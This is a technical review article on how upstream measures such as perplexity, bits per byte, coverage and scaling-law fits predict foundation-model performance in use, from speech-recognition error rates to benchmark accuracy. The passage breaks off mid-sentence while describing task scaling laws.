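# Intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation of foundation models: what upstream measures predict about performance and behaviour in use

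## What the measures are and what each one stands in for

A foundation model is a machine-learning model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term and gave as examples the language models BERT and GPT-3 and the image-and-text model CLIP. Intrinsic evaluation measures the model itself, without reference to a particular application, while extrinsic evaluation measures how well the model does a particular task once adapted to it.

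The most familiar intrinsic measure of a language model is perplexity, which expresses how well the model predicts text it did not see in training. Measuring perplexity takes only some text and one pass of the model over it. Finding out whether a customer-service assistant settles complaints, or how often it invents a refund policy, takes far more work, and the answer may come only after release. Developers therefore use quick, early measures such as perplexity to predict how a model will perform and behave in use.

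### The chain from training to use

Most language models begin with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) throughout a very large body of text. The loss is its average error at this task. Pretraining produces a base model, which testers can already score by counting its correct answers to benchmark questions. Developers then adapt the model by writing prompts for it, fine-tuning it (training it further on examples of the task) or applying reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. A company then builds the adapted model into a product with an interface, filters and perhaps a search tool. Deployed behaviour is what the released model does with real users and tools, and how often.

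| Stage | Typical measure | Later result it helps to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Loss on text kept out of training | Benchmark accuracy of the base model |
| Base model | Benchmark accuracy with a simple prompt | Accuracy after adaptation |
| Adapted model | Benchmark accuracy, human ratings | Performance inside a product |
| Product | Tests on stored inputs, then randomised comparisons on live users | Behaviour across all users over time |
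| Release | Deployed behaviour | None: this is the final outcome |

A surrogate is a measure that an evaluator uses in place of the outcome of interest because it is easier to obtain or available sooner. Whether a measure is a surrogate depends on who is using it. Benchmark accuracy is extrinsic with respect to the loss, and a researcher who forecasts accuracy from loss treats accuracy as the outcome. A product team choosing between two models uses the same accuracy as a surrogate for results in use.

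The people who work on a foundation model at different stages, from creating the data to deploying the model, often belong to different organisations. Bommasani and colleagues describe this sequence as having people at both ends, and treat deployment as a separate decision from building the model. Schneider (2022), in *Foundation models in brief*, points out that the provider of a model and those who adapt it may be different bodies. A provider can therefore have a complete record of the loss but know little about the applications, while an application developer may have only published benchmark scores.

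### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The cross-entropy loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually occurred:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, $w_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $w_{<t}$ is everything before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

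$$\text{PPL} = e^{L}$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both quantities, and they always rank models identically on a given token sequence because one is a monotonic function of the other.

Both are averages per token, and tokens are not a natural unit. A tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, may turn a long word into one piece or into five. Bits per byte avoids dividing by the token count. It takes the total cost of predicting the text, in bits, and divides by the number of bytes $B$ that the text occupies in storage:

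$$\text{BPB} = \frac{-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 p(w_t \mid w_{<t})}{B} = \frac{T}{B}\cdot\frac{L}{\ln 2}$$

*Byte Language Models* (2026) applies this formula to 18,523 documents that served as validation text during the training of the open model OLMo 3. They include web pages, books, code and Wikipedia articles.

Two models can assign a text the same probability and still have different perplexities per token, because their tokenisers split the text differently. Suppose one model splits a text into four tokens and gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.5. These correspond to 1, 2, 3 and 1 bits, or 7 bits in all. The average is 1.75 bits per token, so the perplexity is $2^{1.75}$, about 3.4. A second model splits the same text into seven tokens and gives each a probability of 0.5. The total is again 7 bits, but the average is 1 bit per token and the perplexity is 2. Both models assign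 the whole text a probability of 1 in 128, and if the text is 14 bytes long, both score 0.5 bits per byte.

*Apples to Apples?* (2026) compares 50 small GPT-2 models, each trained on one of ten languages. The training texts were translations of one another, and the five models for each language had vocabularies ranging from 8,192 to 81,920 tokens. A smaller vocabulary makes the tokeniser split text into more tokens. Models with small vocabularies had lower perplexity in every language, and the rank correlation between perplexity and the number of tokens was −0.93.

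Evaluation studies often report correlations. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely paired values follow a straight line, and ranges from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. Rank correlation compares two orderings of the same items, ignoring the size of the differences between them. Spearman's rho applies Pearson's formula to the ranks. Kendall's tau compares the number of pairs that the two orderings put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders.

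Perplexity can also overstate the benefit of changing the tokeniser within one language. *Significance-Gain Pair Encoding for LLMs* (2026) reports that its new way of building a vocabulary lowers perplexity on validation text from 312.8 to 271.5, an improvement of 13 per cent. Bits per character, which divides the total loss by the number of characters, improves by 1 per cent. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss per token, so a fall of about 2.5 per cent in that loss becomes a fall of 13 per cent in perplexity. The new tokeniser also produces about 1.5 per cent more tokens, which cancels more than half of the fall in loss per token when the loss is measured per character.

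Papers disagree about whether bits per byte can be compared directly across tokenisers. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) treats it as directly comparable because the byte count depends on the text, not the tokeniser. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, reject this using the example of an untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. The model needs $\log_2 V$ bits for every token, so its score is the number of tokens per byte multiplied by $\log_2 V$. A bigger vocabulary reduces the number of tokens but increases the bits per token, and the two effects do not cancel. The score is lowest at a vocabulary of about 24,000 on English web text, 504 on Hindi and 117,000 on Russian. Even with the same vocabulary size of 200,000, two published tokenisers give this untrained model scores that differ by 0.88 bits per byte on English.

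Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that no measure can have all three desirable properties: only the true distribution scores best, identical predictions receive identical scores, and untrained models tie. Under bits per byte, untrained models can receive different scores. That seems tolerable when comparing how well combinations of model and tokeniser predict text, which is exactly what bits per byte measures, but it is a poor guide to how much a model has learned.

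A better score in bits per byte does not guarantee better answers either. Schaeffer and Koyejo computed bits per byte on the text of four benchmarks for 85 models with the same layers and training documents but different tokenisers. The strongest Pearson correlation with the benchmark score was −0.30, on the mathematics problems of GSM8K, which leaves more than nine tenths of the variance in scores unexplained. A high correlation was unlikely because the models are similar in quality and their scores spread only 1.2 to 2.4 times as widely as random variation between runs. Noise cannot fully explain the weak correlations, though, because BLiMP, a test of grammar, had the least noisy scores of the four benchmarks and the weakest correlation, 0.02.

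### The same meaning in two languages

Comparisons between languages are even harder, because the texts differ too. A Khmer character typically needs three bytes and a Latin letter one, so the same total loss gives a lower figure in bits per byte for Khmer. Dividing by characters instead makes Chinese always appear hard to model, because it uses few characters per sentence. *Apples to Apples?* recommends summing the loss over sentences that mean the same thing, without dividing by length. In its experiments, this sum did not correlate significantly with the length of the text in bytes, characters or tokens.

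Losses may not be comparable across languages even when the texts have the same meaning. Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026), in *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*, trained small models on the proceedings of the European Parliament and tested them on about 2,000 English news sentences, each with four German versions by human translators. If the loss reflected meaning, the English sentence should have a higher loss than all four German versions or a lower loss than all four. For 47 per cent of the sentences, the English loss fell between the German ones, so the choice of translation determined which language looked easier. With one model for both languages, the figure was 51 per cent.

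Averaging over the whole test set appeared to help. The average loss was 6.91 for English and between 6.43 and 6.64 for the four German sets, so German looked easier every time. Poelman and de Lhoneux then regrouped the German sentences, putting the lowest-loss version of each sentence in one set and the highest-loss version in another. The averages now ranged from 5.89 to 7.23, so whether German looked easier than English depended on the set. Sorting sentences by their loss is an extreme manipulation that no test designer would make by accident, so the sentence-level result is the better guide to the risk in ordinary testing. They also averaged loss per token, whereas *Apples to Apples?* finds that summed loss is more robust across alternative translations.

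Poelman and de Lhoneux accept the ordinary use of these measures. They consider it fair to compare two models on the same test text with the same segmentation, and think the comparison can also be fair with different tokenisers if the scores share a unit such as characters.

### Where "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" come from

The terms "intrinsic evaluation" and "extrinsic evaluation" are older than foundation models. Belz (2009), in *That's Nice . . . What Can You Do With It?*, traces the distinction to Karen Spärck Jones's 1994 paper *Towards Better NLP System Evaluation*. That paper condenses *Evaluating natural language processing systems*, a Cambridge technical report in which Galliers and Spärck Jones (1993) concluded that evaluators of language software paid too little attention to the tasks and settings in which people use it.

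Their scheme gives every system an objective, which is internal, and a function, which is its role in a larger arrangement of software and people. A workshop report on Spärck Jones's talk *Coherent Approaches to Evaluation* reproduces the definitions from the later book version, in which intrinsic criteria concern the objective and extrinsic criteria concern the function. For a translation program, the quality of the translation is an intrinsic criterion, and the ease with which human editors can correct it is an extrinsic one. If one evaluates the program and its editors together, the speed at which they produce a finished text becomes an intrinsic criterion, and the text's value to a reader, such as somebody scanning foreign literature, is the extrinsic one.

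Whether a measure is intrinsic or extrinsic depends on where evaluators draw the boundary of what they are evaluating. Spärck Jones illustrates this with an imaginary program that teaches architecture students to plan houses. Speed of learning is intrinsic if the evaluation covers the program together with its students, but if it covers only the part of the program that handles typed questions, that part's contribution to the students' thinking is extrinsic. Most later writers have dropped this flexibility. Belz defines intrinsic evaluation as assessing a system in its own right, often by comparing its outputs with reference outputs, and extrinsic evaluation as assessing its effect on something outside it, such as how well people do a job with its help.

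The 1990s literature also discussed a problem that foundation models now raise, which is how to evaluate generic language software that has no application of its own. Spärck Jones, whose example was the Core Language Engine from SRI Cambridge, considered intrinsic evaluation of such systems "of limited value" and thought they needed extensive extrinsic testing in many environments. Walter (1998), in a review of the book *Evaluating Natural Language Processing Systems*, disagreed, arguing that evaluators could usefully describe a generic system's limits before anyone gave it a task, and could even work out what classes of task would suit it.

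### Evaluating a model that has no task of its own

Rishi Bommasani, Kawin Ethayarajh and Omar Khattab address the same problem in their section of the 2021 report by Bommasani and colleagues. They call evaluation of the foundation model itself intrinsic and evaluation of anything adapted from it extrinsic.

Evaluation has three purposes in their account, and a general-purpose model complicates each. The first is tracking progress, but comparing two foundation models means adapting both, possibly in different ways. The second is understanding what a model does, which normally requires knowing in advance what to look for, but foundation models acquire skills that nobody planned. The third is documenting a model for others, which becomes a very large task when the model could be used in any number of applications.

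The obvious intrinsic measure is a model's score on its own training objective, such as perplexity. Bommasani and colleagues see two limits to this. First, scores on different objectives are not comparable. BERT learned by filling in missing words and GPT-3 by predicting the next word, so their losses cannot be used to rank them. Second, low perplexity matters only as a proxy for something more meaningful, such as the quality of the text that the model writes. They grant that this relationship had been robust in some contexts, but expect it to break down for more diverse capabilities, unfamiliar domains, and concerns other than accuracy on familiar data.

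They propose two ways around these limits and want evaluators to use both. One is to infer the foundation model's quality from many extrinsic results. Evaluators adapt the model to a wide range of tasks and combine the scores, as benchmark collections such as SuperGLUE do. Because all the adapted models share one base, the combined score reflects the quality of that base, but a high score may also come from skilful fine-tuning. A single score gives little help to a developer who wants to know whether a change in the training data was worthwhile, and it gives a policymaker very little information.

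The other route is to measure properties of the model directly, such as whether it distinguishes grammatical from ungrammatical sentences or how persuasive its writing is. Someone worried about disinformation can interpret a finding about persuasiveness more easily than a SuperGLUE score. Direct study can also reveal abilities that no benchmark tests. Researchers interacting with GPT-3 discovered in-context learning, the model's ability to pick up a task from a description or a few examples in its prompt. Bommasani and colleagues doubt that a fixed set of tasks would have revealed it. They leave open how to measure properties directly in general, but suggest borrowing methods from psycholinguistics and from tests of social bias in people, and having human evaluators explore a model interactively. They concede in a footnote that a direct measurement may still require some task and some adaptation,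 so the two routes are not entirely separate.

For extrinsic evaluation, they mainly wanted evaluators to report the resources used in adaptation. These include the data for fine-tuning, any data that helped developers choose a method, and the degree of access the method requires. Fine-tuning requires access to the model's internals, while prompting requires only the ability to send it text. Without this information, a comparison of two adapted models shows which one scored higher but not why. They also expected benchmarks to become smaller and more varied, because foundation models need few examples to adapt to a task, and they wanted results to cover robustness, fairness, efficiency and environmental impact as well as accuracy. If a leaderboard combines these criteria into one ranking, they would let users set the weights.

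### Predictive validity

A direct measure needs evidence that it measures something important. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the central criterion may be predictive validity, the degree to which a measure statistically predicts the later outcomes it should relate to. The idea comes from psychological testing, and later frameworks for evaluating AI add other kinds of validity. The usual evidence is a correlation across a set of models, and the kind of correlation needed depends on the decision. A developer choosing the better of two models only needs the measure to rank them correctly, but one forecasting a score needs to know how much accuracy will rise for a given fall in loss.

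Correlation is not necessarily transitive. If loss correlates at 0.7 with benchmark accuracy, and benchmark accuracy correlates at 0.7 with results in use, the correlation between loss and results in use can be anything from just below zero to 1, so it has to be measured directly.

Machine translation researchers rely on automatic scores such as BLEU, which compares a system's output with human translations, and they validate these scores by their correlation with human ratings of quality. Belz objects that the ratings are themselves a surrogate, and that nobody tests them. Researchers discard any score that disagrees with the raters, so no result could show that the raters were wrong. In one experiment that Belz cites, doctors rated graphs of medical data above written descriptions of the same data, but made better diagnostic decisions with the descriptions.

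Another experiment, by Belz and Albert Gatt in 2008, compared 15 text-generating systems on eight intrinsic measures and on three measures of how well people performed a task with the output. The intrinsic measures correlated strongly with one another, but either negatively or not significantly with task performance. A correlation across 15 systems has to reach about 0.5 to be significant, so the non-significant results are weak evidence that the measures are unrelated. The negative correlations are harder to dismiss, and the agreement among the intrinsic measures did not predict them.

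## Why a lower prediction loss should help, and when it need not

Frederick Jelinek and three colleagues introduced perplexity in 1977 as a measure of how difficult a speech recognition task was. Classical recognisers combined an acoustic model, which scored how well a candidate transcript fitted the sound, with a language model, which scored how plausible the transcript was as text. Engineers judged a recogniser by its word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Measuring that rate meant running the whole recogniser on transcribed speech, so engineers working on the language model hoped that perplexity would be an adequate substitute.

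### Perplexity and word errors

Some early results were encouraging. The linguistics blog Language Log, in *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise*, describes an experiment by Lee and Chen that varied the language model and kept everything else fixed. A model that predicted each word from the previous one had a perplexity of 110, and the recogniser got 7.4 per cent of words wrong. With a model that used the previous two words, perplexity fell to 58 and the error rate to 5.1 per cent. Chen, Beeferman and Rosenfeld also reported a correlation in 1998. Klakow and Peters (2002), in *Testing the correlation of word error rate and perplexity*, studied the question systematically and found that the logarithms of the two quantities lie roughly on a straight line:

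$$\ln(\text{WER}) = \alpha \ln(\text{PPL}) + \beta$$

With a slope of $\alpha$, halving perplexity is expected to divide the error rate by $2^{\alpha}$. Lee and Chen's two models imply a slope of about 0.58, so halving perplexity should remove about a third of the errors.

In *Towards Improved Language Model Evaluation Measures*, Clarkson and Robinson wrote that the correlation was weaker than researchers had once thought. They developed alternative measures that were as easy to compute and as independent of any task.

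Modern speech recognisers are single neural networks that turn sound into text and can work without a separate language model. Zeineldeen, Zeyer and colleagues added external language models of varying quality to such networks in *Revisiting the Relation Between Language Model Perplexity and ASR Word Error Rate* (2026). In several set-ups, a single straight line no longer fitted the relation between perplexity and word error rate, so they fitted one line at low perplexity and another at high perplexity. The table gives the slope of each line and the reduction in errors it implies.

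| Recogniser and test speech | Perplexity where the slope changes | Slope below / above | Errors removed by halving perplexity, below / above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame-by-frame labels, English audiobooks | 50 | 0.267 / 0.092 | 17% / 6% |
| Frame-by-frame labels, spontaneous Spanish | 450 | 0.046 / 0.014 | 3% / 1% |
| Step-by-step decoder, English audiobooks | 100 | 0.200 / 0.011 | 13% / under 1% |
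| The same decoder, its internal language model subtracted | 100 | 0.294 / 0.007 | 18% / under 1% |

How much a better language model helps depends on what the recogniser has already learned. A decoder that conditions each piece of a transcript on the ones before it learns its own language model from the training transcripts. Zeineldeen and colleagues estimated the perplexity of this internal model at 110, close to the point where the slope drops almost to zero. An external model that predicts worse than the internal one apparently adds very little. The Spanish slopes are probably small for a similar reason, since the external models were trained on only about six times as much text as the transcripts contained, compared with 80 times for English.

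The external model helped more when the recogniser had less information. When the frame-by-frame recogniser could use only 0.3 seconds of sound at a time, the best external model cut its error rate from 40.83 to 18.05 per cent, a relative reduction of 56 per cent. With the full recording, the same model cut the error rate from 5.00 to 3.88 per cent, a relative reduction of 22 per cent.

Perplexity is an average over the words that occurred, so it also doesn't reflect which words compete with one another. A recogniser tends to make mistakes where words sound alike, and its choice then depends on how the language model ranks the right word against its rivals. Suppose a speaker says "port" and the sound fits "court" equally well. One language model gives "port" a probability of 0.02 and "court" 0.01, so the recogniser picks the right word. A second model gives "port" 0.04 and "court" 0.08, so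 the recogniser picks the wrong word, even though this model's loss on "port" is lower by $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural).

Zeineldeen and colleagues changed a single language model's perplexity with little effect on a speech recogniser's word error rate. They divided the model's raw scores by a constant, the temperature, which sharpens or flattens its probabilities, and then retuned the model's weight in the recogniser. Perplexity on the harder English test speech varied from 34.1 to 135.1, while the error rate stayed between 3.71 and 3.87 per cent. According to the line they had fitted to different language models, a perplexity of 135 corresponds to an error rate of about 4.8 per cent, but the sharpened model with that perplexity had an error rate of 3.81 per cent. Changing the temperature multiplies the differences between the scores of rival words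 at any position by the same factor, and the new weight can undo this.

Punctuation conventions can have a similar effect. The team also tested Qwen2, a family of general-purpose language models. When they let a line break mark the end of a sentence, the smaller model's perplexity fell from 355.5 to 167.4, but its error rate stayed at 4.42 per cent. Fine-tuned Qwen2 models that kept their original vocabulary matched the perplexity of a conventional language model but still produced more errors. When they used the recogniser's vocabulary instead, they equalled or slightly beat the conventional model.

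### A bound on classification error

The speech results are correlations, but Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, gave a mathematical reason why a lower loss should help with text classification. They start by observing that many classification tasks can be turned into sentence completion. To decide whether a film review is favourable, for example, one can add "This movie is" to the end and check whether the model gives more probability to words like "good" or to words like "boring". A linear classifier can do this by multiplying the probability of each possible next word by a weight and adding up the results.

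Saunshi and colleagues call a task natural if such a classifier works well when it receives the true probabilities of the next word. Two numbers describe how natural the task is: $\tau$ is the loss that the classifier still has, and $B$ limits the size of its weights. Suppose the classifier instead receives the probabilities of a language model whose cross-entropy loss is at most $\varepsilon$ above the lowest achievable value. Then

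$$\text{classification loss} \le \tau + \sqrt{\frac{2B^2\varepsilon}{\gamma}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is roughly the share of the training distribution made up of texts like those in the task, and it equals 1 if the training and task distributions are identical.

The proof has three steps. First, replacing the true probabilities with the model's raises the classification loss by no more than the root-mean-square error in the weighted sum. Second, the mean squared error on the task's texts is at most $1/\gamma$ times the mean over all training texts, because the task's texts form part of the training distribution. Third, Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the squared error on each text to at most $2B^2$ times the model's excess loss on that text.

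Cutting the excess loss to a quarter therefore halves the second term of the bound. The bound is more useful for showing such relationships than for estimating actual error rates. If the task's texts make up a thousandth of the training distribution, the excess loss on them could be 1,000 times the average, because all of it could fall on those texts. Large weights can also make the bound loose. If the words that indicate the class have a combined probability of only 1 per cent, a classifier needs weights of about 100 to separate the classes by the usual margin. Even with $\gamma = 1$, the excess loss would then have to be 0.000002 nats to bring the second term down to 0.2. A prompt such as "This movie is" raises the probability of the indicative words and so reduces the weights needed.

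Saunshi and colleagues tested the completion idea with a small GPT-2 model. A classifier that used the model's probabilities for at most 30 selected words correctly labelled 82.6 per cent of sentences from film reviews, or 85.4 per cent with a prompt added. Fine-tuning the whole model raised the share labelled correctly without a prompt to 91.4 per cent. Sentence completion thus accounts for much of the model's success on this task.

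The theorem gives only an upper bound on error, and two models with the same bound can perform differently. It also treats a language model as a black box, so it does not account for the effects of architecture or training algorithm. Those effects could matter, because a classifier that used GPT-2's internal features scored 87.5 per cent without a prompt, better than the one that used word probabilities.

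### Equal loss, unequal transfer

Models with the same loss can have internal features of different quality, as Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They needed models with the lowest possible loss, which nobody knows for natural text, so they generated artificial text from sources whose true probabilities they could calculate. The sources were a random grammar, a hidden Markov model (a process that moves between hidden states and emits a token from each), and the language model OPT, restricted to its 2,000 most frequent tokens. The models under test learned to fill in a masked token. All models whose probabilities match the true ones have the same minimum loss, which equals the entropy of the source (3.196 for the grammar and 1.865 for the OPT text).

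Liu and colleagues then compared the models on downstream tasks, such as classifying the hidden symbols in the grammar's sentence structure. Accuracy kept rising when they continued training after the loss had levelled off. Larger models did better than smaller ones at almost the same loss. A model trained with an added objective designed to worsen downstream performance had the same loss as a normally trained one but did worse on the tasks. The effect also appeared when they froze the models and trained only a linear classifier on their features.

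The extreme case is a look-up table that returns exactly the true probabilities. It has the lowest possible prediction loss, but linear classifiers did better with the features of trained language models than with the true probabilities. This is compatible with the theorem of Saunshi and colleagues, which guarantees a classification loss of at most $\tau$ when the excess loss is zero. A model with useful internal features can have a lower classification loss than that.

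Liu and colleagues attribute the differences in downstream performance between models with the same loss to the training algorithm. Many settings of a network's parameters give the same minimal loss. They prove that stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters after each small random batch of text, favours flat settings, where small changes to the parameters hardly affect the loss. In their experiments, flatness correlated strongly with downstream performance among these models. For the grammar and the hidden Markov model, the downstream texts came from the same distribution as the training texts, so a change of data cannot explain the results. But reaching the minimal loss on real, large-scale text took too much computation, and the experiments give little idea of how large the differences are in ordinary pretraining.

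### The coverage profile

A model's output probabilities also contain more information than its loss. Two models can have the same loss even if one makes many small errors and the other makes a few very large ones. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that this difference matters when a system samples N answers from a model and keeps the best one (best-of-N sampling). If a checker can always recognise a correct answer, the success rate of this method is pass@N, the chance that at least one of the N answers is correct.

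Let $\pi_D(y \mid x)$ be the probability of a complete answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ in the distribution that produced the training data, and $\hat\pi(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model gives it. For prompts and answers drawn from the data distribution, Chen and colleagues define

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr\left[\frac{\pi_D(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

The coverage profile gives, for every N, the share of reference answers that the model makes at least N times less likely than they should be. Despite the name, lower values are better.

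If $X$ is the natural logarithm of this ratio, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the mean of $X$, while $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is the probability that $X$ is at least $\ln N$. For a given data distribution, the KL divergence equals the cross-entropy loss on whole answers minus a constant, so ranking models by KL divergence gives the same order as ranking them by this loss.

Consider two models that each have a KL divergence of 1 nat. Model A gives every reference answer $1/e$, or 37 per cent, of its true probability, so $X$ is always 1. Model B is exact on 90 per cent of answers and gives the other 10 per cent only $e^{-10}$, or about 1/22,000, of their true probability. For model B, $X$ is 0 on 90 per cent of answers and 10 on the rest, so its mean is also 1. $\mathrm{Cov}_{10}$ is 0 for model A, because $e$ is less than 10, and 0.1 for model B.

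The table adds pass@N for the simplest case, in which every prompt has one correct answer and the data always contain it.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (nats) | 1 | 1 |
| $\mathrm{Cov}_2$ | 1 | 0.1 |
| $\mathrm{Cov}_{10}$ | 0 | 0.1 |
| pass@1 | 37% | 90% |
| pass@10 | 99% | 90% |

Model B is far better for a user who wants a single answer, but model A is better with six or more samples. Model B would need about 15,000 samples to have a 50% chance of answering one of the neglected prompts. The better choice depends on how many samples the user can draw, which the loss does not measure.

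### From loss to coverage

A low KL divergence does limit how bad coverage can be. For any N above $e$,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\ln(N/e)}$$

By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative and has a small mean cannot often be large. The inequality does not apply directly to $X$, which is negative for answers that the model makes too likely. It does apply to $X - 1 + e^{-X}$, which is never negative and whose mean is at most the KL divergence. The $-1$ is why the bound contains $\ln(N/e)$ instead of $\ln N$. For a divergence of 1 nat and N = 10, the bound is 0.77. Both models in the example satisfy it easily, so it does not distinguish them.

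The bound becomes much weaker for long answers. The log probability of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so the KL divergence over whole answers generally grows with length, even if the error per token stays small. An error of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. N would then have to be about $e^{100}$ (a 44-digit number) for the bound alone to guarantee that the model neglects no more than a tenth of the answers.

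Coverage can be much better than this suggests, and Chen and colleagues explain why using a model with only two answers. If one answer occurs once in 1,000 cases and there are 500 training examples, that answer will probably not appear among them, and a model that copies the observed frequencies will then give it zero probability. This makes the KL divergence infinite, although the model misses only a thousandth of the answers.

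Their main theorem extends this to maximum likelihood in general, the principle behind next-token training. It gives an upper bound on $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ that falls as the training data grow and does not depend explicitly on answer length. Part of the bound also falls as N rises. The theorem assumes that at least one model in the class being trained matches the data distribution exactly, which is a strong assumption for natural text.

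### Why repeated sampling depends on coverage

If a model gives the correct answer a probability of at least $1/N$, then N samples will include it at least 63 per cent of the time, and 3N samples at least 95 per cent of the time. If the probability is only $1/(100N)$, N samples will include it at most 1 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that, with a number of samples proportional to N, the gap in success between best-of-N sampling and a reference way of answering is of the same order as $\mathrm{Cov}_N$, measured against that reference. Good coverage is therefore necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to succeed.

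The training data must also contain good answers. If answers drawn from the data distribution are correct only a tenth of the time, and $\mathrm{Cov}_{N/10}$ is 0.01, the resulting error is about 0.1.

Coverage of complete answers can be stricter than a task requires. If a user only wants the right result, it does not matter whether the model reaches it by reasoning that is rare in the data. For such tasks, Chen and colleagues define a weaker version of coverage that considers only the probability of the final answer. They are less certain about reinforcement learning than about best-of-N sampling. They cite evidence that current reinforcement learning methods can fail without coverage, but the minimal conditions for success remain unknown.

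They demonstrated the conflict between loss and pass@N with small GPT-2-style models that had to find a path through a graph. Each graph had eight intermediate layers of four nodes. In six of these layers only one node led onwards, and in the other two an odd node and an even node did, so every graph had four valid paths. The reference data contained one of them. Where there was a choice, the reference path used odd nodes in odd layers and even nodes in even layers in 90 per cent of the graphs, and did the opposite in the other 10 per cent. The prompt contained enough information to distinguish the two types of graph, but the rule for doing so was too hard for the models to learn at this stage. The models had already trained on a more even mixture of graphs, and the researchers tracked them as they continued training on this one.

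The KL divergence fell throughout, but $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ fell at first and then rose as the model shifted probability towards the more common type. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. A model that cannot distinguish the types and divides its probability equally between the two possible reference paths has a KL divergence of 0.69 nats. Dividing it 90 to 10 reduces the divergence to 0.33, the lowest such a model can reach. However, ten samples include the reference path 99.9 per cent of the time with the equal division and 96.5 per cent with the unequal one. Across the checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), KL divergence and coverage predicted pass@N about equally well when N was small, and coverage predicted it better when N was large.

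Another experiment used graphs with 8, 16 and 24 intermediate layers. Five per cent of these graphs followed a rule that the model could not learn, and the rule applied in half of their layers. The final KL divergence grew in proportion to the length of the path, because longer paths increased the loss on those graphs. Coverage did not change, because the number of those graphs stayed the same. Chen and colleagues chose these mixtures to expose the difference between the two measures, so the results are weak evidence of how often that difference arises with natural text.

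### Choosing a model without the true probabilities

Nobody can calculate $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ directly for a model of natural text, because the true probability of each answer is unknown. The KL divergence is unknown for the same reason, but this matters less when comparing models, because the unknown part is a constant that cancels when one model's loss is subtracted from another's. Coverage has no such constant to cancel. It can be calculated in distillation, however, where a model learns from another model whose probabilities are available.

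For other cases, Chen and colleagues propose a tournament between candidate models. For each pair, the evaluator counts the held-out answers to which one model assigns at least N times as much probability as the other does. A candidate's score is the largest share of answers on which any single rival beats it by this margin, and the candidate with the lowest score wins.

In the two-model example with N = 10, model A gives the neglected tenth of answers about 8,100 times as much probability as model B does, so model B scores 0.1. On the remaining answers, model B's probabilities are only 2.7 times as high as model A's, so model A scores 0 and wins without the evaluator using the true probabilities. In the graph experiment, the tournament also selected checkpoints with better pass@N than the checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence. But the tournament compares the candidates only with one another,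 so it cannot reveal answers that all of them neglect.

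## Predicting benchmark accuracy from loss as models grow

Before an expensive training run, developers usually train a series of small models with the same architecture and data mixture, and extrapolate from their results to the large model. They keep the recipe fixed because changing the training method can alter accuracy without changing the loss, as Liu and colleagues found with artificial text. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) found a similar mismatch with web text, after training copies of a small model on separate groups of processors that combined their updates only every 32 steps. The resulting model chose the right ending for 45.8 per cent of the short scenes in the benchmark HellaSwag. A conventionally trained model with the same number of steps scored 40.7 per cent, despite its lower loss (3.091 against 3.128).

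### The two-step forecast

The usual forecast has two steps. One formula predicts the large model's loss from its size and its amount of training data, and another converts that loss into accuracy. Researchers call such formulas scaling laws. The most common one for loss is

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The first two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. $E$ is the loss that remains however large they become, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers fit the five constants to the losses of the small models.

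Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, proposed an exponential formula for the second step. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters and measured each model's loss on held-out web pages from a collection called C4. They also averaged its error rate over 17 benchmarks, and found that the two were related by

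$$\text{Err}(L) = \epsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ is the error rate of a model with very high loss, while $k$ and $\gamma$ determine how quickly the error rate drops as the loss decreases. The formula also implies that the error rate follows a power law in perplexity.

Gadre and colleagues fitted the loss formula to five small models and the error formula to those five and a larger one. They then forecast the average error rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that needed 20 times as much compute as the six models combined. For three such models, each trained on a different text collection, the forecasts were off by 0.05, 0.14 and 2.94 per cent of the true error rate. The 0.05 per cent result was probably partly luck, because that forecast was off by 10.64 per cent when the largest of the six fitted models was left out.

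Forecasts for single benchmarks were much worse than those for the average, where misses in opposite directions can cancel. On HellaSwag they missed the error rate by 26 to 82 per cent, and on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, by 5 to 29 per cent. The 17 benchmarks were also a favourable selection from 46, since Gadre and colleagues kept only those on which a model with 154 million parameters had scored at least 10 points above chance.

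Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, set out to predict single benchmarks. They replaced the loss on general text with a task loss, the number of bits per byte that a model needs to predict the correct answers to the benchmark's questions. To convert it into accuracy they used a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that the developers of Llama 3 had already used to forecast one benchmark:

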